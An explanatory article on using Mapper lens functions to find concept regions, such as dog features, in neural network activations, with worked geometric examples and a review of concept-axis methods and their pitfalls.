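# Lens functions for finding concept regions, such as dog features, in neural network activations

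## What a lens function is and how Mapper uses it

A lens function assigns each point in a data set a number, or a short list of numbers. For a data set of patients, the number might be body temperature. For a neural network's responses to a set of images, it might be the overall strength of each response, or how far the response lies along a direction associated with dogs. Lens functions come from topological data analysis, a field that studies the shape of data, such as whether a cloud of points falls into separate pieces, closes into a loop or splits into branches. Their main use there is in a method called Mapper, which cuts the data into overlapping slices by lens value and groups the points in each slice into clusters. Mapper then draws a graph with one node per cluster and an edge between any two clusters that share points.

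A neural network's activations form a cloud of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which nobody can plot directly. Researchers have applied Mapper to these activations because it summarizes the cloud as a graph small enough to look at. If dog images occupy their own region of the cloud, part of the graph may consist mostly of dog images. But the user chooses the lens, and a different lens can produce a different graph from the same data, so it helps to know what each step of Mapper does.

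### From one image to one point

An image-recognition network works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Suppose a photograph of a dog passes through a layer with 512 channels. Each channel is a small pattern detector that the layer applies at every position of a 14-by-14 grid over the picture. The layer therefore produces 512 numbers at each of the 196 positions. These 512 numbers form an activation vector, which is the layer's response to one patch of the photograph. Averaging the 196 vectors channel by channel gives one activation vector for the whole image.

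The 512 numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. Processing ten thousand photographs this way gives ten thousand points, and the distance between two points measures how differently the layer responds to the two photographs. The next layer has its own representation space, where the same photographs may be arranged quite differently.

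A concept is a category that people can name and label, such as "dog". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as fur or a dog's snout, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Concepts and features need not correspond one to one. A network could tell dogs from cats by snouts and ear shapes without any single feature for "dog", and a feature for fur would also respond to cats, bears and winter coats.

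The same scheme applies to language models, with a token (a word or a piece of one) in place of the patch. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes these models' internal states as high-dimensional vectors composed of simpler vectors for specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or desperation. If this is right, a concept corresponds to a direction in representation space, or concept axis, and each point's position along that axis is an obvious candidate for a lens.

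### Filter or lens

A lens function is a function f: X → R^d that assigns d real numbers to each point in a data set X. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (Babus and Nasrin, 2026) defines it this way and adds no other requirements. In practice, d is nearly always 1 or 2.

The definition of a lens does not require it to preserve the geometry of the data. A function that reduces 512 numbers to one loses most of that geometry and can give distant points the same value, though Mapper recovers some of the lost information at the clustering step. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) calls the lens a continuous map that preserves the core geometric structure of the data, but this description is better read as an aim for good lenses than as a requirement for all of them.

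The idea goes back to Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), who introduced Mapper in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* and called the function a filter. Their method requires only the filter's value at every data point and a way to compute distances between the points. The filter can be a geometric quantity or any user-defined function that reflects a property under study.

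A lens function is also called a filter function, which is the older name. It is unclear who first called it a lens, but the comparison with a camera and its lens was in print by 2013. *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis for Physicists* (2019) and *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022) use both names, while *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (2024) puts "filter" in brackets. Babus and Nasrin write only "lens". The documentation of the program Python Mapper still lists its options under the title *Filter functions*.

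The "logit lens" and "Jacobian lens" of language-model research translate activations into words by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary, and are different tools from Mapper's lens functions. *Verbalizable Representations* introduced the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

### Building the graph

Mapper takes a data set, a way to measure distance between data points, and a lens. When the lens gives one number per point, Mapper works as follows.

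1. Compute the lens value of every data point.
2. Divide the range of those values into intervals that overlap. The set of intervals is the cover.
3. For each interval, collect all data points whose lens value falls inside it. This collection is a slice. Because the intervals overlap, some points belong to two slices.
4. Cluster the points of each slice, on its own, by their distances in the full space.
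5. Draw a node for every cluster and an edge between any two clusters that have a data point in common. The result is the Mapper graph.

The clustering step also uses the other 511 dimensions. Skycak's *Intuiting the Mapper Algorithm* gives the example of two patients who both have a temperature of 101 degrees Fahrenheit, one from a bacterial infection and the other from flu. A temperature lens puts them in the same slice, but their blood tests differ, so clustering on all the variables can put them in different nodes. Similarly, a picture of a terrier half hidden by a sofa and one of a wolf in full view might have the same score on a "dog" lens, but if the layer responds to them differently enough, clustering puts them in different nodes.

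Mapper draws an edge between two clusters only if they share at least one point. Clusters in the same slice have no points in common, so no edge joins them directly, however close they lie. Clusters from neighbouring slices can be joined by a single shared point. An edge is therefore weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, and it helps to check how many points the two clusters share.

A slice is the set f⁻¹(U) of points that the lens f sends into the interval U. Babus and Nasrin write the finished graph as M = sk₁(N(Ū)), where Ū is the collection of all clusters from all slices. The nerve, N(Ū), records every group of two or more clusters that share a point, and sk₁ keeps only the nodes and edges. With two lenses, overlapping rectangles replace the intervals. Up to four rectangles can meet at one place, so the nerve may contain triangles and tetrahedra. Singh and colleagues kept these,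 but most later users drop them.

### The settings

Practitioners call the number of intervals the resolution and the amount of overlap between neighbours the gain. Singh and colleagues specified the length of an interval instead of the number. For a fixed range and overlap the two come to the same thing, since n intervals of equal length, each overlapping the next by a fraction p of that length, must together span the range R:

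length = R / (n − (n − 1)p)

*A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine* uses the example of four intervals with 20% overlap on the range from 0 to 1. The formula gives an interval length of 1/3.4, or 5/17, which matches the paper's figure.

Higher resolution gives thinner slices, more nodes and finer detail, until the slices hold too few data points to cluster sensibly. Higher gain gives more shared points and therefore more edges. Above 50% overlap, a single point can belong to three or more slices. In an example from Singh and colleagues, four intervals of length 1 with an overlap of two thirds cover the range from 0 to 2, and a lens value of 0.9 falls into three of them.

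Mapper can use any clustering algorithm, and nearly all of them have a setting that decides how close points must be to count as one group. *Genomics Data Analysis via Spectral Shape and Topology* (2022) lists this setting, the scale ε, alongside the number of intervals and the overlap, and tests its graph under varied settings because Mapper's output is sensitive to them.

Singh and colleagues wanted an algorithm that needs only the distances between points and does not require the number of clusters in advance. They chose single-linkage clustering, which starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups. The program records the length of the link at each merger. Links within a real cluster tend to be short and links between clusters long, so a histogram of the lengths often has a gap, and the program cuts at that gap. Singh and colleagues acknowledged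 that this rule tends to pick out only the dense clusters when densities differ a lot, and that one can construct data on which it gives the wrong answer.

A common alternative is DBSCAN, which takes a radius, usually also written ε, and a minimum number of points. A core point has at least that many points within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within ε of one of them. DBSCAN treats everything else as noise. In Mapper, a noise point belongs to no node in that slice, and a point that is noise in every slice it lies in is missing from the graph. A graph of images may therefore leave out the unusual images. Raising ε merges clusters, and raising the minimum number of points turns sparse regions into noise.

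The choice of clustering algorithm matters even on a toy problem. Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique*, ran Mapper on two concentric circles with the height of each point as the lens, 15 intervals and 20% overlap, and changed only the clustering algorithm. DBSCAN recovered two separate rings. Gaussian mixtures and a graph-based method kept the loops but merged the rings. Hierarchical clustering gave a fragmented graph, and k-means, which assumes round clusters, gave a scattered one. This test used one data set and one group of settings, so it doesn't rank the algorithms in general. In the applied papers they reviewed, hierarchical clustering was the most common choice, ahead of DBSCAN.

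### A noisy circle

In a simple example, 200 points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each is then moved slightly at random. The lens is the straight-line distance from the lowest point, which runs from 0 at the bottom to about 2 at the top. Three intervals with 30% overlap cover this range. By the formula above, each has length 2/2.4, or about 0.83, and the next starts 0.58 higher.

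To find the slices, measure how far round the circle each point lies from the bottom, as an angle θ on either side. Its distance from the lowest point is 2 sin(θ/2), which turns the intervals into arcs (the noise shifts the numbers slightly):

| Slice | Lens values | Part of the circle | Points | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.83 | up to 49° on both sides | about 55 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.58 to 1.42 | 34° to 90° on both sides | about 31 on each side | 2 |
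| High | 1.17 to 2 | 71° to 180° on both sides | about 121 | 1 |

The low slice is one arc through the bottom of the circle, and the high slice is one arc over the top. The middle slice has two parts, left and right, whose points all have similar lens values. The two parts are at least 1.1 apart, while neighbouring points on the circle are about 0.03 apart, so any clustering threshold well between those distances gives two clusters. Mapper therefore produces four nodes, one each for the bottom, left, right and top.

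On the left side, the points between 34° and 49° lie in both the low and the middle slice, so an edge joins bottom and left. The points between 71° and 90° lie in both the middle and the high slice, so another edge joins left and top. The same overlaps on the right side join bottom to right and right to top. No edge joins left and right, because they share no points, or bottom and top, because their intervals do not overlap. The four edges form a loop from bottom to left to top to right and back to bottom.

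A one-dimensional lens has thus produced a graph with a hole in it. This happens because the slice goes from one cluster to two and back to one as the lens value rises, and the overlaps connect the clusters in the right order.

Other settings can easily break the loop. With a clustering threshold above 1.1, the two middle arcs merge and the graph is a chain of three nodes. With a threshold below the spacing of the points, the arcs split into dozens of clusters. With no overlap, there are four nodes and no edges. Singh and colleagues used almost the same example, with the distance from the leftmost point as the lens, five intervals and 20% overlap, and their number of clusters per interval also went from 1 to 2 and back to 1. The tutorial *What is Mapper?* gets a loop from a circle with height as the lens and ten intervals. So the loop does not depend on the exact numbers used here, provided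 that the lens runs from one side of the circle to the other.

A lens that does not vary around a loop will miss the loop. On a perfect circle, for example, the average distance to all the other points is the same everywhere. On a noisy circle it varies mostly with the noise, so slicing by it separates the points slightly inside the circle from those slightly outside. Each slice can then be a complete ring, which a clustering algorithm may well report as one cluster. If it does, each node contains a whole ring, and the Mapper graph does not show the loop.

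### The Reeb graph

Mapper approximates the Reeb graph, an object from pure mathematics. If the data filled out a continuous shape, with a lens value at every point, the points sharing one exact value would form one or more connected pieces. In the Reeb graph, each piece becomes a single point. As the lens value rises from lowest to highest, the pieces appear, split, merge and vanish, and their corresponding points trace out the graph.

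With the distance lens on the circle, one point has the lowest value, one has the highest, and two points share each value in between, so the Reeb graph is a loop. The textbook example is the surface of a doughnut standing on its edge, with height as the lens. A horizontal cut gives one closed curve near the bottom, two at the level of the hole, and one again near the top, so the Reeb graph is a loop with a short tail at each end. If the doughnut lies flat, every cut between the bottom and the top gives two curves, an inner and an outer one, so the graph is a loop without tails. The graph therefore depends on the lens as well as the shape, even in the ideal case with unlimited data and no settings to choose.

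Mapper replaces the exact value with an interval and the connected piece with a cluster. According to Singh and colleagues, a cover that is too coarse gives only a simplified image of the Reeb graph, while one that is fine enough recovers it precisely. This precise recovery applies to continuous shapes. With a finite sample, the intervals eventually contain too few points as they shrink. Later theorems address how fine the cover can be for a given amount of data.

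### The usual lenses

A handful of lenses account for most published Mapper graphs, and all of them can take activation vectors as input.

- Norm: the length of the activation vector, √(x₁² + x₂² + …), which measures how strongly the layer responds overall.
- Principal component: the position along the direction in which the data vary most, or second most, and so on.
- Density: how crowded the surroundings of a point are, for instance the sum of exp(−d²/ε) over its distances d to the other points.
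- Eccentricity: how far a point lies from the rest of the data, on average or at most.
- Model output: a number that the model itself computes, such as the probability it assigns to "dog".

Papers define "eccentricity" differently. Singh and colleagues define a family of functions, E_p(x) = ((1/N) Σ d(x, y)^p)^(1/p), where the sum is over all N data points y. Setting p = 1 gives the average distance from x, and as p goes to infinity, E_p approaches the distance to the farthest point. The 2026 breast cancer study uses the average. *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, by Chazal and Michel, uses the maximum and calls the plain sum of distances "centrality", which is confusing because that sum is largest at the edge of the data.

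Chazal and Michel write that the choice of lens depends strongly on what one expects to highlight. They say centrality and eccentricity are sometimes good choices when the analyst has no specific knowledge of the data. In a search for dogs inside a network, norm, density, eccentricity and principal components use no labels, so if dog images gather in one part of the resulting graph, that grouping was not built into the lens. A lens made from the model's "dog" score sorts the images by that score before any clustering happens, so a dog region at the high end is close to guaranteed. The graph can still show how that region divides, such as whether it has two clusters or five, and what the images in each cluster have in common.

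The 2007 paper has good early examples of density and eccentricity lenses. The first uses data from 145 people in a Stanford diabetes study, with six measurements each. An earlier analysis had found a central core with two arms, which corresponded to the adult-onset and juvenile-onset forms of the disease. Mapper with a density lens and 50% overlap found the same core and arms with both three and four intervals. The structure was already known, so this was a test of the method rather than a discovery, but the agreement between resolutions is some evidence that the structure is real. Singh and colleagues argue that a structure which persists over a range of resolutions is less likely to be an artefact.

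Their eccentricity example used three-dimensional models of animals and heads. They took 4,000 points from each surface, measured distances along the surface, and used each point's average distance to the others as the lens. For the horses, three branches at one end of the graph represented the front legs and neck, a middle section represented the torso, and three branches at the other end represented the hind legs and tail. The lens gives all four hooves similar, high values, but clustering separates the legs because points on different hooves are far apart. Different poses of the same animal gave similar graphs.

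Principal components are by far the most common lens in the articles that Madukpe and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers also compared lenses on their two concentric circles, and principal components did best. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so as to preserve the distances between them, was a close second. t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods that draw high-dimensional data in the plane by keeping near neighbours together, broke the rings into fragments. This test is weak evidence about activation vectors. The circles are already two-dimensional, so principal components can only rotate the picture or project it onto a line, and the reviewers warn that the ranking may not hold in higher dimensions.

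### Colour comes afterwards

Published Mapper graphs are usually in colour, but the colours don't affect how the graph is built. Singh and colleagues colour each node by the lens value of its points, from blue for low to red for high, and draw it larger the more points it contains. The colours could instead show another quantity, such as the share of images in the node labelled "dog", without changing any nodes or edges. A different lens, however, would change the slices, and with them the clusters and possibly the whole graph.

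The two kinds of colouring also differ as evidence. Colouring by lens value will necessarily produce a smooth change from blue to red along a chain of nodes, because neighbouring nodes come from neighbouring intervals. If the colour shows dog labels that the lens didn't use, the construction doesn't force the dog images together, so a patch of dog-coloured nodes reflects where the network places them, at least as far as that lens and those settings reveal it.

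## A dog axis worked through by hand

A dog axis is a direction in representation space along which dog images tend to lie further out than other images. The matching lens gives each activation vector x its position along that direction:

f(x) = ⟨x − μ, w⟩ / ‖w‖

Here w is the direction, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The point μ, often the average of the data, has a score of zero. Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, puts the scores in the same units as the distances between points, so replacing w by 10w doesn't change them. Moving μ adds the same amount to every score, so the slices stay the same as long as the intervals of the cover shift by the same amount.

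Published Mapper graphs rarely use a labelled direction like this. *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (2020) considers random linear functions of the coordinates as lenses, which need no labels. The closest precedent is *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), in which Rair, Goupil and colleagues worked with tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or not offensive. They averaged the activation vectors from the last layer of the language model RoBERTa-Large for each class, and used the position along the line between the two averages as one of six lenses. No published Mapper study seems to do the same for an image concept, so the dog example below uses eight invented points in place of real activation vectors.

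### Choosing the direction

The simplest choice for w is the difference of class means, which is the average activation vector of the dog images minus that of the other images.

Another choice is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors. It labels an image "dog" if ⟨x, w⟩ + b is above zero, and training adjusts w and b to get as many labels right as possible. The boundary between the two labels is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and w is perpendicular to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues named this w a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained it on examples of a concept and random other pictures, and the concept did not have to be one of the network's own categories. For some concepts they used only 30 pictures from a search engine. To rule out meaningless vectors, they repeated the training with different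 random pictures, typically 500 times.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes how Network Dissection (2017) matched concepts to single channels by comparing each channel's activations with hand-drawn outlines of objects. Network Dissection's successor, Net2Vec, matched each concept to a weighted combination of channels, which is also a direction in representation space.

A single neuron or channel can still serve as the axis. Then w is 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and the lens is just that neuron's activation. This takes no training, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of features, so a "dog neuron" might also score high on a car.

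A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The training uses no concept labels, so somebody has to work out which of the thousands of directions, if any, corresponds to dogs. The autoencoder also sets weak responses to zero, so most images would tie at zero on a typical direction and fall into the lowest slice. Using the plain projection onto the direction avoids these ties.

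The difference of means and the probe can disagree even when they use the same labelled images. Suppose a dog adds 1 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second, while brighter light adds equal amounts to both. If lighting varies equally in both classes, it cancels out of the averages, and the difference of means is (1, 0). A probe can separate the classes better with (1, −1), even though dogs don't affect the second coordinate, because x₁ − x₂ is 1 for every dog image and 0 for every other image, whatever the light.

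Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the term "distractors" for influences like the lighting. They tested both methods on concepts they had inserted themselves, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. They found the true direction by comparing the activations with and without the timestamp. On three data sets and in every convolutional layer of the image network VGG16, the difference of means lay closer to the true direction, while the probe separated the two classes better. So when used as a lens, the probe should give slices with fewer stray images, while the difference of means should better match how the activations change when a dog is added to an image.

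The gap may be small in practice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained both on 148 kinds of object in another image network, ResNet50, and found the two directions surprisingly similar on average.

The Mapper graph should use images that were not used to compute w, whichever method supplies it. A hyperplane in 512 dimensions can divide up to 513 points in general position in any way, so a probe trained on that few images could fit even shuffled labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 100 images per concept, and all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable on those images. A graph of the training images would show a clean dog region regardless of what the network represents. Rair and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their lens from one set of tweets and drawing the graphs from another.

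### Which directions detect concepts best

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, it used 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept. Each method then scored new texts using activation vectors from two layers of each model. Some of the new texts were made deliberately hard by using a related word in a different sense.

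The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Way of choosing w | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction, chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 |
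| First principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.652 |

The top two results are statistically indistinguishable, so subtracting two averages did as well as training a classifier. The two autoencoder results come from the same autoencoders, and most of the gap between them comes from how well the direction was chosen. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions, which often concern particular words and miss broader ideas. To get a dog lens from a sparse autoencoder, it is therefore better to choose the direction using labelled dog pictures.

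These scores should be discounted somewhat, because a classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from inside the language model, reached 0.914. The texts evidently contained many giveaway words, so an axis can score high without tracking a concept in any deep sense. The benchmark also covers only text and did not test single neurons. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found similar results for images, though. With activations pooled over all positions in the picture, the probe classified 85% of images correctly and the difference of means 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

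### Eight images

Suppose a layer has only two channels, so each image is a point in the plane. Four images show dogs. Two are close-ups of heads, at (4, 3) and (6, 3), and two are close-ups of legs, at (4, −3) and (6, −3). Four images without dogs lie at (0, 1), (0, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1).

The dog images have mean (5, 0) and the other images have mean (1, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0). With μ set to 0, the lens is f(x) = 4x₁/4 = x₁, the first coordinate. A probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes would give the same direction here.

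The cover consists of the intervals [0, 2.5], [1.5, 4.5] and [3.5, 6]. The clustering joins any two points in a slice that are at most 3 apart, and points linked through a series of joins form one cluster.

| Slice | Points | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | the four other images | 1 |
| 1.5 to 4.5 | (2, 1), (2, −1), (4, 3), (4, −3) | 1 |
| 3.5 to 6 | the four dogs | 2 (heads, legs) |

The middle slice contains a head at (4, 3) and a leg at (4, −3), which are 6 apart but end up in one cluster because two other images connect them. The head is √8, or about 2.83, from the image at (2, 1). That image is 2 from the one at (2, −1), which is also about 2.83 from the leg. The highest slice has no other images to connect the heads and legs, so they form separate clusters.

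The lowest node shares (2, 1) and (2, −1) with the middle node. The middle node shares (4, 3) with the head node and (4, −3) with the leg node. The head and leg nodes share no points, so the Mapper graph is shaped like a Y. Its stem runs from the other images to the mixed middle node, and its two arms lead to dog heads and dog legs.

A histogram of dog scores could not show the branch, because the heads and the legs both have scores of 4 and 6. No cut-off separates them. The branch comes from the second coordinate, which the clustering uses but the lens does not. If the clustering used only the scores, the four dogs would form a single cluster, and the graph would be a chain of three nodes.

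The exact form of the score matters too. To sort pictures, Kim and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between each activation vector and the concept vector, which amounts to dividing the score by the length of x. In this example, the points (2, 1) and (6, 3) lie on the same line from the origin, so both have a cosine of about 0.89, while the dogs at (4, 3) and (4, −3) have 0.8. Two pictures without dogs would therefore outrank two dogs. Measuring from the overall average, (3, 0), would rank the dogs first again, so with cosines the choice of μ does affect the ranking.

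### Changing the lens and the joining distance

If the second coordinate is the lens, with the intervals [−3, −0.5], [−1.5, 1.5] and [0.5, 3], the lowest slice contains the two legs at (0, −1) and (2, −1). The middle slice contains all four other images, and the highest contains the two heads at (0, 1) and (2, 1). At a joining distance of 3, each slice forms one cluster. The lowest and highest slices share no points, so the graph is a chain of three nodes.

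The second coordinate is also a concept axis. The average head is at (5, 3) and the average leg at (5, −3), so their difference, (0, 6), points along it. Kim and colleagues call a vector trained to tell two concepts apart a relative concept activation vector, and note that an image's position along it measures which of the two the image is closer to. With this axis as the lens, legs land at one end of the chain and heads at the other because the lens gives them different scores. The dog lens gave heads and legs the same scores, so it can't have produced the split in the Y alone.

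*A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns that an inappropriate filter function can produce a misleading graph. The chain correctly places the other images between the heads and the legs. But half the images in each end node are not dogs, and nothing in the graph suggests that all four dogs have something in common, so someone looking for a dog region would probably miss it.

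The joining distance can change the graph just as much. With the dog lens, lowering the distance from 3 to 2.5 removes the links of length 2.83 between dogs and other images, so the middle slice breaks into three clusters: the pair (2, 1) and (2, −1), the single head, and the single leg. Each of these shares points with only one cluster in a neighbouring slice, so the graph splits into three pieces, one each for other images, heads and legs. An algorithm that requires at least two points per cluster would drop the single-image nodes but still leave three pieces.

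With these intervals, any joining distance from 2 up to just under 2.83 gives three pieces. From 2.83 up to just under 6, the graph is a Y, and from 6 upwards, heads and legs merge, forming a chain. The data therefore support treating heads and legs as different over most of this range, but whether dogs connect to other images depends on whether a gap of 2.83 counts as small. Real activation vectors have no natural unit of distance for deciding this, so a plot of how the graph changes with the joining distance is more informative than any single graph.

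### Near points and equal scores

The difference between two scores is f(x) − f(y) = ⟨x − y, w⟩ / ‖w‖, since μ cancels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖

The scores of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. This makes the lens Lipschitz continuous, a property that *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* also notes for its random linear lenses. Nearby points therefore get similar scores and tend to land in the same slice. If neighbouring intervals overlap by at least the joining distance, any two points close enough to join share a slice. The overlap in the dog example is only 1, too small for this guarantee, but every pair within 3 of each other happens to share a slice.

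The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, because the head at (4, 3) and the leg at (4, −3) have the same score but are 6 apart. Only clustering in the full space can separate them.

Clustering in the full space is difficult because, as Rair and colleagues point out, distances between points tend to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows, so nearness is less informative than in the plane. They used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The inequality above is for straight-line distance, so it has to be adjusted. If two vectors are scaled to length 1, their dog scores can differ by at most √(2d), where d is the cosine distance. Without scaling, there is no such limit. For example, (2, 1) and (6, 3) are at cosine distance 0, but their dog scores are 2 and 6.

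### Grass and collars

The arithmetic works whether or not the first coordinate has anything to do with dogs. If most of the dog photographs were taken on lawns, the first coordinate might measure grass, and the eight points, the slices and the Y would be exactly the same. But a new picture of a dog on a sofa would land among the other images, and a picture of a sheep in a field would land among the dogs. Collars could cause the same problem in indoor photographs.

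Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can classify images using such associations. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". Next they collected pictures without horses that the probe had classified as horses, and trained a second probe to pick out pictures like these. The second probe's training pictures contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way classified an average of 74% of test images correctly, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

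They then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures. The ordinary probe fell from 83% to 55%, and the difference of means from 80% to 54%, barely above guessing. Some of that drop may come from how odd an object looks when pasted onto an unrelated scene. But probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that the lost background explains much of the drop. Images generated to match the ordinary probes' directions also contained grass or hay for horses and water for boats.

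An axis that mixes dogs and grass describes the network correctly if the network recognizes dogs partly by the grass around them. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on a similar case, in which image models identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If the network ignores the grass when it classifies dogs, the axis is wrong, because only the probe relies on the grass.

One way to check is to move the activations slightly along the axis and see how the output changes. ResNet50 has 117 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved dog images slightly further along their dog direction, the predicted probability of the dog breeds rose about 70% of the time. For most other classes it rose about half the time, as expected if the direction were unrelated to them. So the dog direction affects how the network classifies dogs, even if it also carries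 other information. Several late layers showed no clear peak for the dog breeds, however, so anyone using a dog axis has to check it in the layer where they want to use it.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another check. If replacing a picture's background changes its activation vector by Δ, the ratio |⟨Δ, w⟩| / (‖Δ‖ ‖w‖) lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the change doesn't affect the score and 1 if the whole change lies along the axis. In ResNet50 the ratio averaged about 0.06 for ordinary probes, 0.09 for differences of means and 0.01 for probes trained on outlines. A random direction in a space of that size would average well under 0.01, so the background affects the first two axes far more than it would affect a random one.

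The obvious remedy is to include comparison images such as lawns without dogs and collars on shop shelves, so that grass and collars no longer help to separate the classes. This works better for a probe than for the difference of means, because a few counterexamples barely change an average. Using outlines of the objects also helps, though the probes that used them were the least accurate on ordinary pictures in these tests. Pooling the activations over all positions raised the ordinary probe's accuracy on random backgrounds only from 55% to 57%.

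Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the unwanted direction from the concept vector. If v is the ordinary concept vector and u is the vector trained on false alarms, both of length 1, the corrected vector is v − ⟨u, v⟩u, which has no component along u. For "car", this made the traces of road and vegetation much fainter.

Subtracting everything that overlaps with the dog axis would be a mistake. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built axes from pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". Words' positions on these axes correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, and axes for related qualities overlapped, much as the ratings did. Applying a transformation that removes these overlaps reduced the match with human ratings by about 20%. They studied word embeddings, but the same may hold for images. Dogs have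 a lot in common with wolves, so an axis that excludes everything they share might no longer track dogs very well.

Mapper's clustering step helps somewhat, since the sheep in its field may get its own node even if it shares a slice with the dogs. Looking at the pictures in each node can therefore expose a bad axis. Clustering doesn't help with the dog on the sofa, because its low score puts it in a different slice from most dogs.

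### Directions or regions

A dog score also suggests that a point further along the axis is more dog-like. *Zoom Out*, an online essay on interpreting networks, questions this using a network trained to tell cats from dogs. If an output of 1 means "cat", an output of 10 need not mean "ten times as cat-like", because training never gave that value a meaning. The essay defines a concept as a boundary, or set of boundaries, around particular locations in the space, and its author argues in the comments that position is more fundamental than direction. The essay offers no experiments to support this proposal, but there is evidence on both sides.

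*Capsule Lens* (2026) summarizes the case that networks represent concepts as directions, including directions for a language model's refusal to answer and linear representations of space and time. It also lists findings that don't fit, such as days of the week and months arranged in circles. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) recorded activations for prompts that differed only in one word, with 50 prompts per concept. Each concept's activations formed a compact cluster. The clusters for "horse", "pony" and "donkey" lay close together, and the one for "castle" lay far from the animals. The shared wording probably made the clusters tighter than ordinary text would, and the concepts were chosen for illustration. The result shows that activations are localized, but it doesn't rule out a dog axis, because a compact cluster can also lie far along a direction.

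*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) went further and modelled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and directions of variation. This method beat other unsupervised methods at locating concepts and was often better than sparse autoencoders at steering a model's output. That is a stronger argument for regions because it compares how well the two descriptions work. But the regions contain directions too, so the method could be better simply because it uses more information.

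The two views also overlap mathematically, because all the points with a dog score above some threshold form an unbounded region on one side of a hyperplane. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a human concept as a set of points and each neuron of a sparse autoencoder as the region where it is active. The intersection of several such regions can be much smaller, and different concepts may need different numbers of neurons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) raises the related possibility that many local features together cover a concept's shape. If a network represents dogs this way, one autoencoder direction might respond only to a terrier's face seen from the side.

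The formula for the dog axis can fail when the dogs occupy a bounded region. Suppose four dogs are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and four other images are around them at (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. A linear probe also fails, because no straight line separates the two classes. The distance from the average dog works as a lens here, because it is 1 for every dog and 5 for every other image.

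But the same distance lens does badly on the first eight images. The average dog there is at (5, 0), halfway between heads and legs, where no image lies. All four dogs are √10 away from it, and so are the images at (2, 1) and (2, −1). The distance to the nearer of two centres, one for heads and one for legs, would separate the classes, but it requires knowing about the two groups in advance, whereas a direction can be used without knowing how many regions there are.

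Mapper can also find a bounded region even when the lens is a poor axis for it. In the example where other images surround the dogs, suppose the lens is the first coordinate. The slice from −2 to 2 contains all four dogs and the images at (0, 5) and (0, −5). Each of those two images is 4 away from the nearest dog, so at a joining distance of 3 the dogs form a separate cluster in the middle of the axis. A node of dogs can form away from the high end of the graph, as long as the gap around the dogs is wider than the joining distance.

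## Cats and dogs in VGG16 through principal components

Principal components can be computed without labels, whereas a dog axis requires labelled pictures of dogs. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, Goldfarb (2018) used principal components as lenses on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The network was VGG16, which has 16 layers of trained weights and sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Goldfarb reports that VGG16 gets the label right 70.5% of the time and has the right label among its top five 90% of the time. Goldfarb wanted to see what the misclassified pictures had in common.

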